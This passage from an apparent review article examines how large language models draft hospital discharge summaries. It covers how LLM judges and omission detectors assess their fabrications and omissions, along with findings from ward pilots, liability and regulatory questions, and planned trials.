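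Results were worse when Dasula and colleagues had six models answer their 46 audit questions about 50 discharge summaries. The models gave the same answers as a clinician 72% to 81% of the time. Much of this agreement would occur by chance because most answers were the same, so the researchers also used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

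Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 0.50, and the worst reached 0.37. A single clinician provided the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect that clinician's mistakes.

Because false statements are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a draft has 29 true facts and one false one, and the judge labels 90% of each kind correctly. It will usually flag the false fact, but on average it will also flag about three true ones, so roughly three in four flags will be wrong. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. *CuraView* flagged 29% of the sentences in 25 summaries by an older medical model, but its developers called this a screening estimate because no physician had confirmed the flags.

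### Three key facts and a jury of ten models

In MedFactEval, Grolleau and colleagues reversed the procedure. A physician first chooses the facts that a good summary must contain, and language models then check whether the draft includes them. This avoids searching a long and possibly faulty record and focuses the check on facts that matter.

The researchers randomly selected 30 general medicine patients who had spent 2 to 14 days in Stanford's hospital. Senior physicians read each patient's original discharge summary and chose three key facts, sometimes from a language model's suggestions. Of the 90 facts, 46 were about diagnoses, 36 about changes in treatment and only 5 about follow-up. For Mr A, the facts might be his pneumonia, his kidney injury and the instruction not to restart ramipril yet. Ten language models then voted on whether the draft contained each fact and, in a separate vote,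 on whether the draft contradicted it.

Seven physicians also judged whether key facts were present in 60 drafts, half generated with GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1. On the GPT-4o drafts, the models' majority vote agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.81. A single physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because both figures measure agreement with a majority.

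On the DeepSeek drafts, the jury's kappa was 0.75, 0.02 above a single physician's. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.11 worse to 0.15 better. The lower end is just beyond the 0.10 shortfall the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the evidence that the jury matches a physician is weaker for these drafts. Voting probably helped, because the full jury agreed with the physicians more closely than any single model did.

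MedFactEval found that GPT-4o's drafts contained only 48% of the key facts when the model received all the notes in one prompt. This rose to 65% with MedAgentBrief, in which the model starts from the admission note and the last progress note, then adds information from the other notes one at a time. Stanford later tried this procedure on its wards. Depending on the system, the drafts contradicted between 10% and 25% of key facts. One draft said that a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when the team had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, so the next doctor would not have known to ask why the first drug was stopped.

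The choice of key facts limits what MedFactEval can find. Three facts cannot cover a complicated stay, and an invented appointment will pass unless it conflicts with one of them. The physicians also took the facts from the original discharge summary. If that summary left out a pending test, as many do, the test could not become a key fact. Some key facts may have first appeared in the discharge summary, so a model working from the earlier notes could not have known them, but MedFactEval would still count them as omissions.

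### How much of a physician's summary is in the notes

Adams and colleagues found in 2022 that physicians' hospital courses often contain information that the available notes don't. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its new method, FairSumEval, splits both the physician's summary and the model's into atomic facts, then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary also contains it.

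The researchers applied it to 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. Two models with 70 billion parameters, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 and the medical Med42, each wrote a discharge summary for each stay from the notes. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, split the texts into facts and checked them against the notes. It found support for 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries, 65.4% of the 10,417 in Llama's and 63.5% of the 11,900 in Med42's.

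The physicians' summaries were much longer, so the three sets contained similar numbers of supported facts. These are the totals for the physicians and Llama:

| | Supported by the notes | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the physicians' summaries | 6,301 | 27,221 |
| … of which Llama's summaries also contained | 2,091 | 516 |
| Facts in Llama's summaries | 6,814 | 3,603 |
| … of which the physicians' summaries also contained | 3,240 | 946 |

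The two numbers of supported matches, 2,091 and 3,240, differ because a match requires every important detail. If a physician wrote "doxycycline 100 mg twice a day" and the model wrote "doxycycline", the physician's text covers the model's fact but the model's text does not cover the physician's. FairSumEval therefore averages the two counts. Let R and G be the numbers of supported facts in the physicians' and the model's summaries, and let a and b be the numbers of those facts that the other side also stated. Then

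M = (a + b) / 2

overlap = M / (R + G − M)

Subtracting M stops shared facts from counting twice. An overlap of 0 means that the summaries share no supported facts, and 1 means that they share all of them. For Llama, M = (2,091 + 3,240) / 2 = 2,665.5, so

overlap = 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 2,665.5 / 10,449.5 ≈ 0.255.

Dua and colleagues also report 0.255, but they averaged the overlap across stays, so the exact match is a coincidence. For Med42, the pooled counts give 0.244 and the average across stays is 0.236.

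An overlap of 0.255 means roughly 40% of each side's supported facts also appeared in the other's summary. Llama's summaries left out two-thirds of the supported facts that physicians had included, and Med42's left out 57%. FairSumEval gives a normal potassium level the same weight as a cancer diagnosis, so these percentages include unimportant facts as well as important ones. Llama also included 3,574 supported facts that the physicians had not, some of which may have been useful.

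For facts without support, the average overlap was 0.030 for Llama and 0.026 for Med42. Such low overlap would be expected if physicians took those facts from sources the models did not have. Surprisingly, the standard word-overlap scores tracked agreement on unsupported facts better than agreement on supported ones. Across the stays, the correlation between Llama's ROUGE score and its overlap with the physician was 0.49 for unsupported facts and 0.10 for supported ones. A developer who chose the model with the best ROUGE score could therefore get one that imitates physicians' unsupported statements instead of one that finds the important facts in the notes.

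### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

"Unsupported" means that the judge did not find the fact in the notes it received, so the result does not show that physicians invented four-fifths of their summaries. If a doctor copied Mr A's last creatinine result from the laboratory system into his discharge summary, the result would be true but unsupported, because FairSumEval used only written notes and left out laboratory tables and medication orders. Nobody has checked how many of the 27,221 unsupported facts were true.

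Missing notes probably explain much of the low figure. According to Chung and colleagues, MIMIC-III lacks notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics as well as the wards. For 18 of the 200 stays, the models had three or fewer notes. In the Japanese study by Ando and colleagues, people who searched the complete inpatient records found 61% of the segments from physicians' discharge summaries. That study covered only 24 summaries and counted larger pieces of text, but the gap between 61% and 18.8% suggests that the missing notes matter a great deal.

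The models' input limit also forced the researchers to keep only the earliest notes from 86 stays. In the other 114 stays, where nothing was cut, support was even lower, at 14.3%. Dua and colleagues take this as evidence that cutting the notes did not cause their result, and it does make that explanation unlikely. However, these 114 stays fitted within the limit because they had few notes, so many may be stays whose ward notes are missing from MIMIC-III.

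The use of whole discharge summaries probably contributed too. The physicians' summaries contained about 168 facts on average, while the median hospital course in the VeriFact study had 49. The two programs split text differently, but many of the extra facts must come from medicine lists, test results and instructions for the patient, which doctors often write only at discharge or copy from other parts of the record. The 18.8% therefore applies to whole summaries, and Dua and colleagues give no separate figure for the hospital course. In the Japanese summaries, limiting the count to the hospital stay raised the share found in the records only from 61% to 68%, so the choice of section may matter less than the missing notes.

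The judge was also strict. It had to reject a fact if a single meaningful detail was missing or required an inference. To check its labels, the researchers gave 797 facts to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" labels and 86.0% of the "no support" labels. If Claude was always right and these rates apply to the physicians' facts, the true share with support would be

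0.188 × 0.899 + 0.812 × 0.140 ≈ 0.28.

The judge's errors would then explain some of the low figure, but most facts would still lack support. Clinicians checked only ten of the "no support" labels and disagreed with one. With so few cases, as many as 40% of these labels could be wrong, which would raise the true share of supported facts to about half. Repeating the analysis with different random settings gave nearly the same result, but repetition cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

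The same correction would only lower Llama's figure from 65% to 64%, so the contrast between physicians and models is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Unlike the physicians, the models had no patient to talk to and no other records, so their unsupported facts must be inventions, inaccuracies, inferences, general advice or mistakes by the judge. Llama's summaries contained about 18 unsupported facts each. In San Francisco, physicians found only about 1.2 inaccuracies and fabrications per narrative by GPT-4 Turbo. The models and documents differ, but such a large gap suggests that the judge rejected many statements that a clinician would accept.

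### What a high score can hide

Even a perfect judge would approve an error already in the notes, such as Mr A's levothyroxine dose. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats the record as true, and that an old error can remain there after someone has corrected it in a newer note. If doctors have copied the error into several notes, the search may return mostly the outdated version. Checking against more of the record is more likely to find the correction, but also brings in more old errors.

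Strict checking can also penalise good medical reasoning. Mr A developed a rash while taking co-amoxiclav, and a careful doctor would write "possible penicillin allergy" in the summary. None of his notes uses those words, so a judge that forbids inference would reject this useful warning along with the invented clinic appointment. A more lenient judge would accept the warning, but might also accept the claim that Ambien caused a patient's confusion, or accept the draft's wrong expansion of "PE" as a paraphrase.

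*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* adds a second check for claims that the supplied source neither confirms nor contradicts, by searching 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. The search can show whether penicillins cause rashes, but not whether Mr A is allergic to them. For facts about a particular patient, someone still has to ask the patient or a doctor who was there.

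A draft can also score highly on the share of supported facts by including very few of them. A single true sentence about Mr A's pneumonia would score 100%, while a detailed draft with 28 supported facts and two minor errors would score 93%. The drafts in the VeriFact study had a median of 164 words, compared with 334 for the physicians' texts, and their high support rates don't show whether they were complete enough to use. VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and MedFactEval finds only those a physician has anticipated, so researchers have built separate tools to detect omissions.

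## 2025 to 2026: use on hospital wards and responsibility for errors

In August 2025 Stanford began a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief on a hospital ward. In earlier tests on past stays, its drafts had contained more of the key facts than drafts from a single prompt. Stanford Report's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the ward as a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California, where 11 hospitalists received drafts about their own patients. Unlike the reviewers in the blinded comparisons, these doctors knew the patients and had to sign the final summaries. *JAMA Network Open* published the findings in May 2026.

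### How MedAgentBrief builds a draft

The procedure that Grolleau and colleagues designed has three steps:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pilot, writes a first version from only the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. The model reads the remaining progress notes one at a time, in date order. It picks out the important information in each, works it into the draft and attaches a tag that identifies the note.
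3. In a last pass, the model looks for unsupported statements in the draft and corrects them. Software then turns the tags into links to the source notes.

The result has a one-line summary, a short narrative and a section on each medical problem. Grolleau and colleagues excluded standard advice to patients and any recommendation not in the notes. That should help prevent the kind of invented follow-up found in the San Francisco emergency summaries.

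For Mr A, the fictional pneumonia patient, the model would write the first draft from the notes of days 1 and 5. This draft could include the instruction about ramipril but not the atrial fibrillation or the TB culture. The model could add those only in the second step, if it recognised their importance in the notes of days 3 and 4. The last step might remove an invented clinic appointment, but it would not restore a missing culture, because it checks only what is in the draft. The extra steps also make each draft slower and more expensive to produce than one from a single prompt.

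On the ward, software ran the procedure every midnight and emailed the drafts to the physicians, who could edit or ignore them. It produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, since most patients stayed several nights. Physicians used text from a draft in 219 of the final summaries, or 57%.

### The errors physicians reported

The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. If the drafts were left unedited, they saw no potential for harm in 88, a potential for mild harm in 11 and a likelihood of moderate harm in one. They thought the mild harm unlikely in nine of the 11. Stanford Report gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, which cannot be right because the total would be 110.

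The one draft with a moderate rating stated that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug as a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. Two investigators later disagreed with the rating and judged that the draft posed no risk.

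epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives three reasons for many of the omissions. Some events happened after midnight, when the software had already written the draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes. In other cases the model had the fact but did not treat it as important. A hospital could fix the first problem by generating the draft again at discharge and the second by giving the model the results. The third is the old problem of salience. The omitted facts included competing diagnoses that the team had not ruled out, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

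The data included only omissions that a physician had noticed, so the researchers' point that physicians could identify them during review was bound to be true. Nobody systematically compared the drafts with the notes, and the real rate could therefore be higher than 25%.

The physicians also chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. Unused drafts therefore made up 43% of the drafts at discharge but only 12% of those with feedback, and a physician may well have left a draft unused because it was poor. The published totals do not show how many of the 12 drafts with some potential for harm were unused. If none were, and the rated drafts were typical of their groups, about 8% of all the drafts at discharge had some potential for harm. If all 12 were, about 43% did. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 12% is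 only a rough estimate of the rate among all drafts.

No physician reported potential for severe harm, but with only 100 ratings, this is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 4%. The patients on this unit were also less seriously ill than many in a large teaching hospital.

### Time and burnout

In the record system's logs, five of seven physicians spent less time on a typical discharge summary than before the pilot, and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. The largest saving, which TechTarget wrongly reports as the average, was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, and could be due to chance (P = .13). Nearly a third of physicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. Some of that extra saving may be real, because the logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary, not time spent reading notes elsewhere. Stanford Report suggests another explanation, that correcting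 a text feels easier than writing one.

The physicians' average score for work exhaustion, a measure of burnout, fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = .03). Ten physicians answered the surveys before and after, and two of them scored higher afterwards. Their average mental workload did not change significantly.

The pilot had no control group. The researchers compared August to October with the preceding months, so changes in staffing or patient numbers, or the physicians' enthusiasm for a tool they had wanted, could have affected the scores. A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives some idea of how much the lack of a control group matters. According to the trial listing (Syfrah, 2026), the researchers gave half of 284 outpatient clinicians a tool from Epic that summarises a patient's earlier notes before a visit, while the other half worked as usual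 for 90 days.

Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points with the tool, less than half the change at Stanford. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per patient. The comparison is loose because the tools and workplaces differ, but it suggests that some of the relief is real and that a study without a control group may overstate it. Even the randomised result may partly reflect expectation, because the clinicians knew which group they were in and opened or otherwise interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries. That share halved between the first month and the third, and 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limits.

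### Summaries for the doctor who is reading the record

The Los Angeles tool gives clinicians an overview of the record, which they are not meant to paste into a note. It does not write hospital courses. Two other evaluations often cited as evidence about AI summaries in hospitals also concern tools of this kind.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten emergency and primary care physicians in San Diego try an early version of Epic's tool in August and September 2024. The physicians worked in a test environment with recent patients' records. The tool used the original GPT-4 to summarise earlier discharge summaries, emergency notes and clinic notes. The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, finding 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information,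 20 of confusing content and 5 of fabricated or erroneous information. One summary could attract several remarks, so these counts don't show what share of summaries had each problem.

Another 27 remarks concerned the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens for notes and summary together. One physician found that only two notes fitted. Newer models have largely removed this problem. But some facts, such as an assessment for a kidney transplant, were missing from summaries even though the tool had the right note.

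According to the paper's discussion, one of the five errors was changing the severity of a narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". But according to the physician's comment quoted in the paper, the heart specialist had written "severe" and the summary had "moderate". If the physician was right, the error could have led a reader to delay treatment rather than begin it too early.

The third evaluation, a 2026 preprint from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, covered an Epic tool called IP Insights. An Epic product timeline in a UT System presentation (2025) lists it separately from the discharge summary tool. Staff at seven hospitals generated 706 summaries with IP Insights. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, and that an automatic checker examined 40,452 statements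 and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations.

That is about seven flagged statements per summary, whereas the Stanford physicians reported a fabrication in only one draft out of 50. Both the tools and the methods differ. The Stanford physicians reported what they happened to notice, while the Mount Sinai checker examined every statement. The checker's accuracy is uncertain because physicians validated it on just five summaries. They agreed with it on all but nine of the 295 statements (96.95%). If it made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if they were all false alarms and about 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to show whether the checker works equally well for a surgical patient and one with heart failure.

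The 5.8% is harder to interpret, because a long record contains many old, duplicated and routine notes, and a good overview might need few of them. But a tool can't report what is in a note it doesn't read. The researchers also generated summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. One doctor might therefore read about a complication that the next doctor's summary leaves out.

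In the Los Angeles trial, the record system did not store the summaries in the patient's chart. A mistake could therefore mislead the doctor who read it but, unlike an error in a hospital course, would not appear in a signed note for others to copy. It would also be hard to find out later what the doctor had seen.

### The English pilot

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, an NHS trust in London, is testing a tool called AI-assisted discharge summarisation. The pilot is part of the British government's AI Exemplars programme, which aims to free hospital beds by speeding up paperwork. In February 2026, senior doctors warned that such tools could lose clinically relevant information and put patients at risk (*AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn*, 2026).

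The doctors' concern about omissions is well founded, since physicians at both Stanford and San Diego complained about missing information far more often than about invented facts. But the trust's patients would not necessarily be safer without the tool, because doctors in the London comparison by Goldsmith and colleagues rated the model's summaries more complete than those written by clinicians. Counting the beds freed would not address the doctors' objection, because a patient can leave just as quickly when the summary omits a pending biopsy result.

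### Who answers for an error

A clinician who signs a discharge summary takes responsibility for its contents, including text that a model drafted. Kahl and colleagues similarly write that a physician must verify a chart summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. This is the opinion of physicians, not of a court, but hospitals also present these tools as drafts or aids that a professional must check.

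The arrangement works best for errors the signing doctor can realistically catch. Mr A's doctor wrote or read the instruction not to restart ramipril, and could fairly be blamed for signing a summary that said to restart it. It is less reasonable to put all the blame on a doctor who took over on the last day and missed an omission from the first week, especially if the hospital introduced the tool to save the time a full check would take. The studies of editing give little reason to think doctors restore most missing facts.

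The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, which wards may use it, how long doctors have to check drafts and whether anyone audits the results. It may also be liable for its employees' negligence. In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital normally claims against the trust rather than the individual doctor.

The vendor controls much that neither the doctor nor the hospital can change. In San Diego, Epic supplied the model, the token limit and a single fixed prompt for every specialty. Kahl and colleagues expect similar results wherever hospitals use the same prompt. A flaw in that prompt could affect many patients. Epic's record system covers 56.9% of American acute hospital beds, according to KLAS Research figures in *Activated Not Audited* (2026), a report by IdemLabs, which sells audits. An Epic spokesperson quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026)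 said clinicians use the company's patient summaries more than 16 million times a month.

Whether a patient or hospital can recover money from the vendor depends on the contract and on national law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That could be difficult if a doctor had reviewed the text, and harder still if nobody had kept the original draft. Hospitals therefore have a reason to store each draft alongside the final text and a record of the model version used.

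### Whether the software is a medical device

Medical device law can require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe and to report serious incidents. In the EU, Britain and the United States, whether the law applies to software depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. It may cover a program that recommends a treatment, but generally not one that only stores or transmits records.

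A tool that drafts hospital courses is somewhere between the two. Its maker can argue that it rearranges existing information for a professional who edits the result. But the tool also determines which facts the next doctor will see, and that doctor uses them to choose treatment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software in a higher risk class when its purpose is to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a tool's classification depends largely on whether the manufacturer's stated purpose includes informing such decisions. The Los Angeles trial's registration, for example, describes Epic's tool as intended only to summarise, not to support clinical decisions.

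American law does not treat some software that advises health professionals as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Links to source notes may help a vendor argue that its tool meets this condition, although they cannot reveal omissions. A 2024 article in *JAMA*, summarised in This Week Health's *AI generated clinical summaries require more than accuracy*, warned that summaries could reach clinics without any check by the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that differences between summaries of the same record might change doctors' decisions. The results from Mount Sinai provide some evidence for the second concern.

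Under these general tests, two summarisers built on the same model could be classified differently if one also suggests a diagnosis or a change of medicine. A hospital would have to ask for the manufacturer's stated purpose and classification in each country, and ask again when the vendor adds functions.

### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals have traditionally learned of safety problems from clinicians, patients and families. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy centre at Duke University, points out that patients often cannot tell that an AI tool was involved in their care, so they are less able to report its errors. Mr A might notice a false statement that he had a clot in his lung, but he would have no reason to blame the software. The hospital might then record his complaint as an ordinary clerical mistake.

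Ratings from feedback buttons are easy to collect but can mislead. Epic required the San Diego physicians to grade each summary as positive or negative, and they graded 133 of 208 as positive. Their written comments revealed faults in some of the summaries they had graded positive. Average scores can also hide faults in individual notes. Since November 2025, Duke's health system has used a tool to generate notes about patients' social needs at discharge, such as housing or transport, for 13,491 hospital stays. DIHI (2026), the Duke institute that built the tool, reports average quality scores from clinicians above 4.75 out of 5. Writing a note on social needs is also a narrower task than summarising a hospital course.

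The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a tool for rehabilitation discharge summaries that cut the median writing time from 23 to 10 minutes. Staff checked 11 of the summaries for safety, and nine contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify.

A small sample can reveal common errors, but not a change in the rate of rare ones. Suppose serious errors rise from 1% to 2% of drafts after the vendor changes the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need to check about 2,300 drafts from before the change and 2,300 from after it. At an hour or more per thorough check, few hospitals could spare the staff time. A more realistic approach is to run an automatic checker on every draft and have clinicians examine a random sample of the flagged drafts and another of the unflagged ones, to see what the checker misses.

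Monitoring also has to restart when the tool changes. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then replaced it in April 2026 with a similar tool from its health record supplier. The pilot's error rates do not apply to the replacement. According to Stanford Report, the researchers plan to build a system for evaluating vendors' tools. They had designed MedFactEval with continuous checks of this kind in mind.

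### Trials under way

CLEAN, a randomised trial planned by Pavol Jozef Šafárik University in Slovakia, addresses several weaknesses of the Stanford pilot. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* gives the protocol. The researchers will assign 786 consecutive discharges either to a physician writing the hospital course as usual or to one who can edit a draft from a model running on the hospital's own computers. They will exclude nobody, so the trial should include the long and complicated stays that earlier studies left out. The trial was not yet enrolling in mid-2026.

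A committee will judge the safety of each summary without knowing how it was written. A summary counts as safe if it contains all the important information and nothing false, so omissions carry the same weight as fabrications. The researchers will also assess unedited drafts and drafts edited by residents or specialists, which should help show how much editing improves safety.

The drafts will count as non-inferior if the trial rules out a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points in the share of safe summaries. Under the usual statistical conventions, 786 discharges are enough for this only if more than 90% of summaries in both groups pass. That may be optimistic for such a strict definition. The London doctors would not have signed 30% of clinicians' summaries without major changes. If the same share failed in this trial, it would need more than 2,000 discharges. With only 786, it could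 end without a clear answer even if the drafts were just as safe.

Other studies are less advanced or narrower. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of Large Language Model in Assisting Discharge Summary Notes Writing*, the Mayo Clinic has withdrawn a pilot it registered to prepare for a larger randomised trial of whether assisted discharge summaries improve care without worsening patients' outcomes. In a follow-up to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Groningen researchers are studying how physicians edit drafts and whether this saves time. CLEAN's main outcome is the safety of the text, so even a clear result would not show whether patients whose doctors use drafts miss fewer tests or have fewer medication errors after discharge.

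## 2025 to 2026: detecting what a draft leaves out

Physicians in Stanford's ward pilot reported omissions more often than any other error, but they could report only the ones they noticed. Software to find the rest is harder to build than software to find fabrications. To find fabrications, a program can split the draft about Mr A, the fictional pneumonia patient, into statements and compare each one with his notes. This method can't detect that the draft leaves out his TB culture, because there is no statement to compare. To find omissions, a program has to start with the notes, identify which of several hundred sentences matter (their salience), and check whether the draft contains them (its coverage).

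Most research on errors has focused on fabrications, which may be the wrong priority. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, cites a study in which language models gave medical responses that could cause serious harm in 23% of cases. Omissions accounted for 76% of those responses.

### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

The simplest detector is an LLM judge that reads the source and the summary and reports whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested such judges on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They made 500 pairs of notes and evaluated the judges on 495 of them. One note in each pair was complete, and the other was the same note with a fact removed, added or altered. A good judge should give the faulty note the lower score.

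The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying the question, the form of the answer and the number of repetitions. With ties counted as half, the judges ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A hospital would not have a complete note for comparison, which makes the task harder still. When judging one note at a time, the version that ranked pairs best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

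These judges all used one model from OpenAI's GPT family, with no time for reasoning. A Gemini model also did much worse at detecting omissions than other errors, but one version of it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Detection rates therefore depend on the model. The weakness also appears outside medicine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. The models found inserted text easily, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find deleted text. One proposed explanation is that language models work by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate.

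Doctors may not have this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Messages are much shorter than hospital records, so this is only weak evidence of what doctors would catch in a hospital course.

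The judges improved when a model first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked whether the note contained each one. One system that worked this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the omissions. They did especially badly when the removed fact still appeared under another heading, as often happens in clinical notes.

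A list of facts also doesn't show which ones matter. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). Two other models, using a written rubric on a larger set of details, reached 0.66. A consultation contains perhaps a few dozen facts worth checking, but the notes from a hospital stay contain hundreds, so a detector for hospital courses has even more need of a good way to measure importance.

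### Effect on the diagnosis, and gaps in meaning

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for weighting missing facts by how much they could affect the diagnosis. It was applied to summaries of what patients tell a doctor at the start of a visit. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the conversation, marked those missing from the summary and listed up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rated each missing fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

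This rating could undervalue a fact that is the only clue to an unlikely disease. GPT-4 therefore also grouped the facts for and against each diagnosis by the bodily process they pointed to. Pain and swelling in the same place, for example, both suggest inflammation, so a summary that omits one still contains the other. A fact in a group of n facts received 1/n points, and a fact alone in its group received 1. The score for a summary was

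Σ max(i, 1/n)

where the sum covers all the missing facts, i is the importance rating, and n is the size of the smallest group that contains the fact. In one example, a woman complained of tiredness and dizziness. The summary left out her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three details worth 0.1 each, including a trip to the mountains of Vermont, for a total of 1.8. The trip could become critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease.

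Three doctors checked 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time about its importance. The importance figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the doctors' forms already contained GPT-4's importance ratings and the doctors only had to change the ones they disagreed with.

Relevance to diagnosis is a reasonable measure of which facts matter at the start of a visit, but a poor one for a summary of a hospital stay, because doctors usually know the diagnosis by the time the patient leaves. Mr A's exposure to his brother's tuberculosis would score highly because it is the only fact of its kind. The instruction not to restart ramipril supports no diagnosis and might score only 0.1, although omitting it could lead to kidney damage.

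*OmitEHR* describes Embed-KDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, as a method that looks for parts of the source that the summary does not cover. It does not estimate how important those parts are. The method turns passages from both texts into embeddings, which can be pictured as points on a map. It then uses kernel density estimation, a standard statistical technique, to measure how densely the summary's points cluster around each point from the source. A passage from the notes with few or no summary points nearby is a possible omission.

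This method takes little compute because no language model has to read the record and assess it. But if the draft mentioned neither a normal potassium level nor a pending TB culture, both would register as missing, and the method cannot rank one above the other. It may also miss a lost negation, because "restart ramipril" and "do not restart ramipril" score as similar on most measures of meaning.

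### Two thresholds and a limit on what they miss

*CARE*, published in June 2026, describes a system that estimates salience and coverage separately and sets its thresholds with a statistical guarantee. It works on sentences from the source:

1. GPT-5-mini grades each sentence five times for importance, as essential (1), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0). Software averages the grades.
2. It also grades five times whether the draft leaves the sentence out, from fully covered (0) to omitted (1), and the software averages these grades too.
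3. The software highlights the sentence for the doctor if both averages reach their thresholds.

Suppose the importance grades for Mr A's TB culture are one "essential", three "relevant" and one "not relevant", which average 0.5. All five coverage grades are "omitted", which average 1. In one calibration for hospital courses, the thresholds were 0.30 for importance and 0.05 for omission. Both averages exceed these, so the software would highlight the culture. It would ignore a normal potassium level with an average importance of 0.1.

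The researchers chose thresholds using a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known errors. GPT-5, a stronger model, labelled which source sentences were important and which of those the draft omitted. The thresholds were then set with conformal risk control, which keeps the average rate of missed errors below a chosen limit. The method is easiest to follow in the part of the system that flags fabrications, because that part has only one threshold.

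Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled drafts and accepts a 15% risk that a new draft contains a fabrication the software fails to flag. For each possible threshold, the software counts the drafts with at least one unflagged fabrication, k. It then uses the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

(k + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.15.

So k can be at most 14. Adding 1 counts the next, unseen draft as a failure, which compensates for choosing the threshold on the same cases used to evaluate it. If new drafts resemble the calibration set, the average risk will be no more than 15%. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but the software then has to flag more sentences. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, it had to flag every sentence.

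The software uses two thresholds to detect omissions. The researchers considered 441 combinations of these thresholds, and some would look safe by luck. The software therefore tests the combinations in an order fixed beforehand, starting with those that highlight the most, and stops at the first failure. Each test measures the average share of a draft's omissions that the software fails to highlight. A combination passes only if there would be at most a 5% chance of a result that good if the true share were above 15%.

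With 100 calibration cases, a combination that missed 6% of omissions on average would pass easily, because that probability is at most about 1%. One that missed 10% would fail, even though 10% is also below the limit, because the probability could be as high as 27%. With fewer than 19 cases, no combination can pass, even with no misses, so the software highlights the whole source. Otherwise, it uses the passing combination that gives doctors the least to read.

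The importance and coverage thresholds have to be chosen together. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage threshold, the average share of omissions missed in hospital courses rose to 49.8%.

### What the guarantee is worth on hospital courses

The researchers tested the system on 500 hospital courses that Llama 3.3 generated from MIMIC-IV. As in some earlier benchmarks, the source was the rest of the discharge summary, not the notes from the stay. The system missed 10.4% of a draft's omissions on average, within the 15% limit. But it missed at least one omission in 63% of the drafts. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average share missed.

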